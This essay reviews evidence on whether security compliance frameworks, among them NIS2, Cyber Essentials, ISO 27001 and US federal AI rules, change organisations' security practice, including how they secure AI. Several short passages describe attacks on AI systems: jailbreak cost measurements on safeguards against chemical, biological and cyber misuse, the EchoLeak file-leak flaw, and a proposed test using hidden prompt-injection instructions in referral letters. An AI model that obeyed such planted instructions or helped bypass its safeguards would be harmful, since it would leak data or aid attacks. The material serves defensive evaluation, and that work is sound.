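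The median organisation's security spending rose from €0.7 million in 2022 to €1.4 million in 2023 and €1.5 million in 2024. Most of the increase came before the NIS2 deadline of October 2024. ENISA's *Navigating cybersecurity investments in the time of NIS 2*, which covers 1,350 organisations, describes its 2023 figures as a snapshot from before implementation. Companies may have been preparing for the directive, but they may also have been reacting to ransomware. The surveys have no comparison group of similar organisations that NIS2 does not cover.

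The extra money has not gone mainly to security teams. Security staff make up an average of 10.6% of IT staff, the lowest share ENISA has recorded. Philippou and colleagues conclude that organisations are putting more of their budgets into technology and outside services. A company that buys a monitoring tool still needs an employee or contractor to respond to its alerts.

When asked what their spending had achieved, 45% of respondents mentioned better compliance, 41% better risk management, 35% faster or more accurate incident detection, and 26% better incident response. Only 4% had seen no measurable improvement. These answers suggest that practice is changing, but they come from people whose organisations had just spent the money, and the survey did not check them against incident records.

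The time organisations take to install security updates is a more concrete measure. In the 2022 edition, 56% took more than a month. In the 2025 edition, the chart shows that about 60% took more than a month to fix critical flaws in critical systems, although the text gives 63%. The questions and samples differed, so these figures do not prove that organisations have become slower, but they show no sign of improvement even though spending doubled. In addition, 30% of organisations, and 63% of small and medium-sized ones, had not assessed or tested their security in the past year, although NIS2 requires policies for judging whether security measures work.

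Cyber Essentials, the UK government's certification scheme, is narrower than NIS2. It covers five kinds of technical control: firewalls, secure settings, user access, malware protection and security updates. For the basic certificate, an organisation assesses itself and a certification body reviews its answers. A higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, adds independent testing.

The *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), which the UK's technology ministry (DSIT) commissioned from the research company Pye Tait, compares 606 current and former certificate holders with 516 organisations that had never held a certificate. Of the certificate holders, 76% had taken preventive steps beyond the scheme's five controls, and 91% said the scheme had made them more confident that they could consistently reduce their risks. But the organisations that had never held a certificate were about as confident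 in their security. The evaluators suspect these organisations were overconfident and accept that certificate holders may be too.

Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have put the controls in place without the scheme. If they are right, certification did little to change their security. The evaluators recruited them largely through certification bodies, so the sample may over-represent the scheme's supporters. The evaluators weighted the comparison group to match the certificate holders by size and nation but did not match individual organisations, so the two groups may already have differed in how careful they were before certification.

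The evaluation also covered 53 organisations that held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate but not a Cyber Essentials one, and 42% of them said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls. The ISO certificate covers a management programme, so an organisation can pass the audit while lacking some basic technical safeguards. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

There is little direct evidence on whether ISO/IEC 27001 makes organisations more secure. Gandal, Moore and colleagues cite two studies in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. Toftegaard (2022) found that certification had mixed effects on the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. Malliouris and Simpson (2019) found that shares did worse than expected when companies became compliant. Share prices reflect what investors think of the cost and news of compliance,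 which may have little to do with whether attackers can get in.

### What full compliance leaves open

An organisation may meet every requirement of a standard and still have weaknesses that the standard does not address. Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020), in *Compliance Cautions*, looked for such weaknesses in three US standards for federal tax information, card payments and the electricity grid. Six researchers examined the texts line by line, assuming that an organisation followed every requirement exactly as written. Madhavan and colleagues later used a similar method on the AI documents.

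The researchers found 148 problems, including vague deadlines, outdated technology and unclear divisions of responsibility. Four compliance experts checked 49 of them, confirming 36 from their own experience, considering 10 plausible elsewhere and rejecting three. The researchers chose mainly the more serious problems for this check, so the high rate of agreement may not hold for the other 99.

The assumption of literal compliance has some basis in practice, since all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as checklists. Stevens and colleagues also cite the American retailer Target, which auditors certified under the card payment standard in September 2013, two months before a huge data breach. This single case shows that a certified company can still suffer a serious breach, but not how often that happens.

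Stevens and colleagues did not compare companies that follow a flawed standard with companies that follow none, so those that follow one may still be safer. Their method can improve a standard, and their findings had already led to one change in the card payment standard by the time they published.

### The claim of 92% fewer insurance claims

On 23 October 2024, the day the Cyber Essentials evaluation appeared, the UK's cybersecurity minister, Feryal Clark, said in a speech, *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, that the government could now prove that the scheme worked. She said that, according to "recent insurance data", certified organisations were 92% less likely than others to make a claim on their insurance.

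The evaluation gives a figure of 80%, based on claims from 2022, which it takes from the National Cyber Security Centre's 2023 annual review rather than the evaluators' own surveys. The evaluators did not try to measure successful attacks, because attacks can be rare and organisations may be reluctant to disclose them.

The 80% figure compares organisations that have the same insurance policy, so it isn't explained by differences in what the policies cover, but it could still reflect differences in how careful the organisations are. In the example above, selection alone produced a reduction of 79%. The five controls do block common attacks, but the scheme's true effect could be much smaller than either 80% or 92%.

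Insurance claims may also fall by more than breaches do. An organisation cannot claim for a breach it does not notice, and it may forget that its certification package included insurance. To reduce these problems, researchers could follow companies that obtained certificates only because a government contract required them, since these companies are less likely to have certified because they were already careful. Contracts were the main reason for certifying for 35% of the certificate holders in the evaluation.

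The controls are also widely said to deal with around 99% of vulnerabilities reachable from the internet. In one study behind such claims, researchers tested 137 vulnerabilities against model company networks. The controls fully mitigated 69% and partly mitigated another 29%. Woods and Seymour object that the researchers assumed prompt updates, which ENISA's figures show is unrealistic for many organisations. The researchers also chose vulnerabilities at random, whereas attackers choose the ones that work best.

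Even if the scheme is highly effective, it can have had only a limited effect on the country as a whole. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that about 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations, fewer than 1%, held a certificate in February 2024.

### Breaches in American hospitals

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter*, Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied more than 5,000 US hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They recorded how many of ten security technologies each hospital used and whether it had a reported breach each year. Hospitals that used more of these technologies had slightly more breaches, although the researchers had expected fewer. The result hardly changed when they compared technology use in one year with breaches in later years, which suggests that purchases made after a breach do not fully explain it.

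The researchers propose that some hospitals make security technology part of daily work, while others adopt it symbolically, for appearance. In the hospitals they classed as symbolic adopters, more security technology was associated with a rising risk of a breach. In the others, the risk stayed roughly level after 2006, although the researchers had expected it to fall.

However, the researchers did not observe how the hospitals used their technology. A statistical model divided the hospitals into two groups according to how their risk of a breach changed over time, and the researchers interpreted one group as symbolic adopters and the other as substantive adopters. The finding that symbolic adopters fared worse is therefore partly built into the method. Most of the characteristics that distinguished the groups fitted the researchers' theory, which gives it some separate support. For example,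 smaller and older hospitals were more likely to be in the symbolic group, but they may simply have had less money for security staff.

The study's total of 938 breaches also overstates the number of separate events. If a company that owned 20 hospitals had a breach, the researchers generally counted it for all 20, because most hospitals share an electronic index of patients within their group.

An earlier hospital study by Kwon and Johnson (2014), as summarised by Gandal and colleagues, was more encouraging. It found that hospitals that invested in security before suffering any breach were less likely to have one later. Looking at these early investments avoids the problem of purchases made after an attack, but the hospitals that made them may also have been more careful in other ways.

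### Attacks on Israeli companies

Gandal and colleagues deal with selection more directly, using an official survey that 2,500 Israeli companies were legally required to answer. Of the 2,020 that responded, 993 knew about the government's cybersecurity guidance, which included a document of more than 140 pages published in 2017. The researchers studied these 993 companies, 46% of which had handled an attack in the past 12 months.

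At first, companies with more precautions appeared to have more incidents. The researchers suspected that many had added the precautions after an attack, so they used an instrumental variable, a factor that is linked to the number of precautions and affects incidents only through that number. The factor they chose was whether a company said it had fully implemented the government's guidance.

| | Fully implemented the guidance | Partly or not at all |
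|---|---|---|
| Companies | 384 | 609 |
| Average number of precautions, out of 20 | 15.8 | 14.7 |
| Share that handled an attack | 42% | 49% |

If the 1.1 extra precautions account for the whole difference of seven percentage points, each precaution reduces the chance of an incident by about six points. The full analysis also adjusts for company size, industry and internet use. For large companies that use cloud services, having 18 precautions instead of 13 reduces the estimated chance from 81% to 58%, or between four and five points per precaution. In the group most at risk, adopting six basic precautions, such as strong passwords and prompt updates, reduces the chance from 80% to 42%.

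These estimates depend on the assumption that implementing the guidance affects incidents only through the number of precautions. Gandal and colleagues defend the assumption, but they also interpret full implementation as a sign that a company is vigilant. A vigilant company may also train its staff better or configure its software more carefully, and the estimated effect of the 20 precautions would include these benefits.

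The survey counted any attack that a company had to handle as an "incident", including unsuccessful attempts. Only about a tenth of the companies with incidents reported harm, so the researchers could not study harm. A fall from 80% to 42% therefore does not mean that successful breaches, or the losses from them, fall by the same amount.

The study is better evidence for the precautions than for the guidance. Companies that had fully implemented the guidance used, on average, only about one more of the 20 precautions than other companies did. Either the guidance had little effect on the number of precautions, or many companies already used most of them.

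The number of precautions may also matter less than how well an organisation maintains them. In the studies that Woods and Seymour reviewed, the best predictors of fewer incidents were installing updates quickly and limiting what attackers can reach from outside, for example by switching off unneeded services. Multi-factor authentication reduced compromises of individual Microsoft accounts by 99%. But in a study of whole organisations by the insurance broker Marsh, it had the weakest link to fewer claims of the controls tested. Organisations may have left some accounts unprotected, or Marsh's clients may have faced more capable attackers. An auditor who records only that an organisation has multi-factor authentication would miss any unprotected accounts.

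### Identity theft and disclosure laws

Few studies measure harm to the people affected. *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) examined US state laws that require companies to tell customers when their personal information has been lost or stolen. Using reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009, it found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. It also cites an estimate that company breaches caused up to 35% of known identity thefts, so the reduction is at most about 2% of all identity theft.

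This design avoids selection among companies, because each state's law applied to careful and careless companies alike. But the states chose when to pass their laws, and those with a growing problem may have done so sooner.

Less identity theft does not necessarily mean better security. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing* (2024) describes how disclosure laws could push companies to improve their security through fear of losing customers and fear of lawsuits. But the laws may also help customers protect themselves, for instance by prompting them to watch their bank accounts after a warning. Harm could then fall even if companies suffer as many breaches as before. The paper calls the effectiveness of these laws "far from settled".

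Small effects are also easy to miss. A 2008 draft by Romanosky and colleagues found no statistically significant evidence that breach notification laws reduced identity theft, and a trade publication reported that the laws didn't work. *Please read more carefully* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2008) objected that failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there is none. The version published three years later did find an effect. An average can also hide differences between laws. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work* notes that they vary in whether companies must tell regulators, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a company has to notify anyone.

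None of these studies measures the GDPR's effect on security, which is harder to isolate. The GDPR began to apply throughout the EU on the same day, so researchers cannot compare member states that adopted it early with those that adopted it late. It also made companies report many breaches that they could previously have kept quiet, so recorded breaches could rise even as security improved. Researchers could avoid this second problem by measuring security practices instead of breaches, for example by scanning public servers to compare how quickly companies installed updates before and after the law applied.

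The table sorts the main evidence by what it measures and how it deals with selection.

| Evidence | What it measures | How it deals with selection |
|---|---|---|
| Philippou and colleagues | Spending and reported practice | No comparison group |
| DSIT | Reported practice and confidence | Weights for size and nation only |
| Stevens and colleagues | Flaws in the standards themselves | Does not arise, because the study assumes full compliance |
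| UK insurance figures | Claims | The 80% figure compares holders of the same policy |
| Angst and colleagues | Reported breaches | Checks the order of spending and breaches |
| Gandal and colleagues | Attacks handled, including attempts | Uses an instrumental variable |
| Romanosky and colleagues | Identity theft | Studies laws that companies could not opt into |

### Box-ticking or a higher minimum

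Critics of compliance say organisations treat it as box-ticking, doing what an auditor will check and little else. Stevens and colleagues cite evidence that many organisations carry out the required work only before an audit, then neglect it until the next one. One organisation in their study assigned 10% of its workforce solely to compliance, and some of those people might have done more good fixing weaknesses that no standard mentions.

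Laws can strengthen the incentive to adopt a framework only on paper. Choi (2025), in *NIST's Software UnStandards*, describes a 2018 Ohio law that protects businesses from liability for data breaches if they implement appropriate controls, such as those in the NIST Cybersecurity Framework. The law rewards better security if courts demand proof that the controls worked in practice, but if courts accept written policies as enough, businesses can qualify without improving their security.

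Critics who see compliance as box-ticking have to explain why some organisations do more than their auditors require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) found that organisations in essential services add their own security measures to fill gaps in the mandatory programmes. Critics can reply that this confirms that the programmes are inadequate. The Israeli results are harder for them to explain, because basic precautions of the kind that frameworks commonly require seem to prevent incidents. They have to argue that companies would have taken the same precautions without any framework.

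Defenders of compliance say it raises the minimum standard of security. A hospital that has neglected security may install updates for the first time because a regulator requires it, although one with an excellent security team may gain little from a list of basic controls. In ENISA's survey, about 81% of banks felt prepared for an attack through a supplier, a higher share than in any other sector. This offers some support for the argument, because banking regulators pay particular attention to suppliers. However, the banks were assessing themselves, and they also tend to have more money for security than organisations such as water companies.

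Defenders of this view have to explain why so many organisations still fall below the minimum. In ENISA's survey, 28% of organisations took more than three months to fix critical flaws in critical systems. Among companies that manage other organisations' IT, the figure was 45%. Defenders can point out that NIS2 is new and that many national laws were late, so the survey mostly shows conditions before regulators began to enforce it. That answer is reasonable for now, but it will be much less convincing if the figures have not changed by 2028.

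The two views also lead to different, testable predictions. If frameworks raise the minimum level of security, the organisations that were weakest beforehand should improve most, and the improvement should last. If compliance is mostly box-ticking, security should improve shortly before each audit and decline afterwards. Researchers could distinguish the two patterns with unannounced tests throughout the year, but not with yearly questionnaires.

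The evidence supports raising the minimum standard for a few basic controls more strongly than it supports frameworks as a whole. Woods and Seymour are more sceptical, concluding that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk because so much depends on how organisations implement them. This goes further than their evidence allows, since few of the studies they reviewed tested causes. Both are affiliated with Coalition, a cyber insurer whose data they use, although their findings mostly favour routine maintenance over commercial products.

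They prefer policies that help organisations decide what to fix first. Attackers only ever exploit about 5% of known vulnerabilities, so requiring organisations to fix every flaw within a set number of days would waste much of their effort. CISA's Directive 26-04 already sets such priorities for US agencies. The directive concerns when agencies make repairs, so researchers could check its effect on practice by comparing repair times before and after June 2026.

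## Whether frameworks have changed how organisations secure AI

There is less evidence about AI than about security in general, and it is more recent. Most of it comes from surveys, inspections of government agencies and outside ratings of AI developers. It often shows whether an organisation has a policy, but rarely what the organisation would have done without a framework.

### Businesses that use AI

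DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), the first edition with a section on AI, covers a representative sample of 2,112 British businesses, surveyed between August and December 2025. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted AI tools, 4% were adopting them and 6% were considering it. Among businesses in these three groups, 24% had security practices for managing the risks of AI, 38% planned to introduce some within 12 months, and 31% had no plans to.

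The 24% is a share of a group that includes businesses only considering AI, so the share among actual users could be higher, up to about 35%. That limit assumes that all the businesses with such practices, about 7% of all businesses (24% of 31%), already use AI.

A "practice" could be a full inventory with regular testing, or a one-line rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot. The results don't show what kind of practice businesses had in mind, or whether a framework had prompted it. Some respondents could not have said whether one had, since 18% did not know if their business held a Cyber Essentials or ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, even though DSIT sought out the person most responsible for cybersecurity.

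Large organisations may find it harder than small ones to list the AI they use. In June 2026 the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) found that larger businesses were much more likely than smaller ones to be unsure how much AI they used and how many employees used it. A company that can't estimate this probably doesn't have a complete inventory of its AI. The ONS treats the results as early indications because the questions are new.

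UpGuard's figure that more than 80% of workers use unapproved AI tools is weaker evidence, because the company sells security products and has a commercial interest in making the problem look large. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from the university research institute Stanford HAI, finds that more organisations are adopting responsible AI policies, but that these efforts are growing more slowly than the use of AI. The number of policies could therefore rise while the share of AI systems that anyone has checked falls.

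### Federal agencies under a binding rule

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also set rules for "high-impact" uses, in which an AI system's output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to either introduce safeguards for these uses, including testing, impact assessments and monitoring, or discontinue the uses. The memorandum covers AI risks in general, not just security.

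The 2025 US federal inventory lists 3,611 AI uses, more than double the previous year's 1,757, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an outside reconstruction of OMB's data, counts 445 of them as high-impact. Agencies reported established pre-deployment testing for 45 of these and testing in progress for 82, and gave no answer for the other 318.

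A system with a blank entry may still have been tested. Some blanks are probably for systems that agencies have not yet put into use, which are exempt from the safeguards. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, has 215 high-impact systems in the data, but its April update listed only 90 as deployed. The inventories may also contain errors. GAO found in an earlier review that 15 of 20 agencies had submitted incomplete or inaccurate ones.

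The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April deadline. The table gives some of the results from its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

| Agency | Response to the deadline |
|---|---|
| Labor | Paused or discontinued uses that did not meet the rules |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
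| NASA | Removed uses that did not comply, but had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records management system as not high-impact |
| Energy | Reclassified two versions of Microsoft's Copilot as not high-impact |

Homeland Security missed the deadline and posted its updated inventory in July, as FedScoop later reported.

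These responses are among the better evidence that a rule changed what organisations do. The Department of Labor linked its decisions to the federal standards, and it is hard to see why several agencies would otherwise have withdrawn systems at about the same time. But the agencies were reporting on their own conduct, and reclassifying a system is much easier than testing it. Researchers could get a firmer answer by checking whether agencies retired high-impact systems more often than other systems in the months around the deadline.

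OMB's test depends on how an agency uses a system's output, so a system that is very exposed to attack can fall outside the high-impact rules, leaving the agency to rely on its ordinary security programme. The Energy Department may have been right to reclassify Copilot, since an office assistant's answers are seldom the main basis for a decision about someone's rights. But Microsoft 365 Copilot had EchoLeak, the flaw that could have leaked an organisation's files.

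The Department of Agriculture had largely not applied that programme to its AI. USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026), a report by the department's inspector general, examined 82 AI uses in operation. A departmental rule from 2014 requires a senior official to review every IT system's security, accept the remaining risk and authorise the system before it goes into use. No official had authorised 73 of the 82 uses, and two of the other nine lacked required documents.

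The existing rule already required the department to authorise these AI systems, so no new framework was needed to establish that duty. The inspector general concluded that the department had prioritised adopting AI over securing it. NIST's overlays would not have helped much, because better AI controls only benefit an agency that puts its AI systems through the process that applies them.

The department did better on requirements that it could meet by appointing someone or publishing a document. It named a chief AI officer and published a strategy, a compliance plan and an inventory, but it did not update its internal policies for AI or introduce the safeguards for high-impact uses on time. *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, by the privacy group EPIC, reviewed 31 agencies' plans under an earlier version of the rules. The only positive theme it identified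 was wide adoption of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That finding should be treated with caution because a plan records what an agency intends to do, and the department published its plan but did not introduce the safeguards on time.

Good practice can also go unrecorded. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) describes an inspection of five AI uses at the US tax agency. Staff told the inspectors they had checked whether the data was suitable, but four of the five cases had no documents on testing. The inspectors accepted that checks had taken place, but without records nobody can repeat them or judge how thorough they were. Five cases are too few to estimate how common the problem is.

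The Veterans Affairs inspector general found that clinical staff had received AI chat tools without proper oversight, which limited the department's ability to monitor errors, according to FedScoop. The inspection ended in February, so its findings don't contradict the department's April statement that it had complied. A repeat inspection would show whether the completed entries reflect a change in clinical practice.

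### What AI developers disclose

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. One of the commitments was to protect unreleased model weights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies on each. A company got a point only if documents it had made public by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 76% of the items, and the whole team settled the rest.

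Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. Of the eight commitments, companies scored lowest on securing model weights. The three indicators for this commitment were cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies scored zero on it, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, with two points each.

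The paper gives two averages for weight security, 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results. With 16 companies and three indicators, 48 points were available. Only five companies scored any points, and none scored more than two, so the total was at most ten. The 22.9% figure cannot be right, because it would require 11 points. The 17% figure corresponds to eight points, which fits the scores.

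The correct figure still measures only what companies disclose about their security. They had not promised to publish how they protect their model weights, and Wang and colleagues accept that some details would help an attacker, so a company with excellent security could score zero. The commitment also had little relevance to some of the companies, which develop few models. The same method raised scores on the commitment to label AI-generated audio and images, where 14 companies got full marks, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

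The study also has no scores from before 2023, so it cannot show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. The selection problem may explain this gap too, since Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already fitted the commitments better.

Later comparisons show that securing model weights has become a standard topic in developers' policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the features of policies from 12 developers. Three of them, Cohere, Meta and Nvidia, were among those that scored zero in Wang and colleagues' assessment, which used older evidence. They may have improved their security since, or only written down their intentions. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) is more detailed,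 with 65 weighted criteria drawn partly from nuclear power, aviation and finance, but it too grades companies' commitments.

The most recent of these ratings, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), comes from a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. Seven experts graded nine developers using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. These are not security grades. One of the 37 indicators covers rewards for reporting vulnerabilities, but none is specifically about protecting model weights.

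Public material also can't include what a company has not discovered. Evidence collection for the index ended on 3 June 2026, about two months before Anthropic identified its January test incident. Anthropic may still deserve a higher grade than its competitors, but better evidence of its security would have to come from auditors who can inspect its systems and records.

The index reports that five developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing hints that regulation influenced what they wrote. But the index also found that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules on who decides, so the effect on practice could be small.

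### Testing the safeguards themselves

Researchers can avoid the selection problem by testing the same AI system with and without a safeguard. A positive result shows that the safeguard works, but not that a framework led anyone to use it.

Results often depend on how hard the attacker tries. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, therefore compares four leading models by what it would cost an attacker to reliably bypass their safeguards and get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. If each attempt costs $10, a safeguard that cuts the success rate from 20% to 2% raises the average cost of a success from $50 to $500. That might discourage a curious customer, but probably not a criminal who expects to steal thousands of patient records. An attacker who only wants dangerous advice can also switch to whichever model is cheapest to defeat.

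There is less evidence that the recommended controls work against prompt injection. Reddy and Gujral ran no experiments, and Anthropic's simulation compared models rather than framework controls.

A hospital could test one of those controls by giving its booking agent the same referral letters twice, some with hidden instructions, and restricting the addresses the agent can write to in only one of the two runs. It should count how many attacks still succeed within the permitted addresses and how many genuine messages the restriction blocks. The testers should also be able to change the hidden instructions after seeing the defence, as a real attacker would, because otherwise a filter that recognises only known attacks could appear very effective.

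### A study at the NIS2 size threshold

Researchers could use the size threshold in NIS2 to test whether a security law changes how companies secure AI. In the sectors it lists, NIS2 generally binds a company with 50 staff but not one with 49, although the two are otherwise much alike. If companies just above the threshold secure their AI noticeably better than those just below it, the law is a likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

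To measure the effect of NIS2, researchers should plot security practice against company size on each side of the threshold and look for a sudden jump at 50 employees. Directly comparing small companies with medium-sized ones would be misleading because the two groups differ even without the law. In the UK, where NIS2 does not apply, DSIT found that 41% of small businesses and 62% of medium ones had carried out a cybersecurity risk assessment. Researchers could also run the same test on British companies, which should show no jump.

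They would also need to exclude companies that NIS2 covers because of their finances or services, regardless of how many staff they have. They should count the staff of parent companies and subsidiaries where the law does. An unusually large number of companies with exactly 49 staff would suggest that some were staying small to avoid regulation, which would make the two sides less comparable.

The main outcome could be whether a company that uses AI has an inventory of its AI systems and has tested them. Inspectors should ask to see the records and, ideally, not know which side of the threshold the company is on. The table uses DSIT's figure of 24% as a rough starting point for companies below the threshold. It shows how many AI-using companies the study would need on each side of the threshold for an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% significance level.

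| Share with AI security practices | Comparing two averages | Looking for a jump at 50 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 24% to 44% | 85 | 340 |
| Rises from 24% to 34% | 320 | 1,280 |
| Rises from 24% to 29% | 1,220 | 4,880 |

Testing for a jump in practice at the size threshold takes about four times as many companies, because those far from the threshold provide less information about a change there. This estimate assumes that companies are spread evenly across the size range and that practice otherwise changes steadily with size.

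If 40% of companies near the threshold use AI, which is close to DSIT's figure for medium businesses, detecting a ten-point effect would require about 6,400 companies, half on each side of the threshold. Existing surveys are far too small. Philippou and colleagues had only about 180 respondents from small and medium-sized enterprises, many of which were probably far from the 50-staff threshold. Researchers would almost certainly have to combine data from several countries.

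The study could need an even larger sample. If only 80% of the companies above the threshold knew that the law applied to them and acted on it, a ten-point effect would shrink to eight points, and the sample would have to grow by more than half. Companies below the threshold may also improve their security because customers such as hospitals or power companies demand it. The law would then have changed practice on both sides of the threshold, and the study would underestimate its effect.

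A study that measured attacks instead of practices would need even more companies. In DSIT's survey, 1% of businesses had experienced a ransomware attack in the past year. To detect a fall to 0.5%, the study would need about 19,000 companies in each group, and attacks on AI systems may be rarer than ransomware attacks.

A jump at 50 staff would also show only the effect of the lighter supervision that important entities receive, since most companies just above that size are important entities. Companies in the Annex I sectors generally become essential entities at 250 staff, so a second comparison there could test whether closer supervision makes companies secure their AI better, though there are fewer companies of that size to study.
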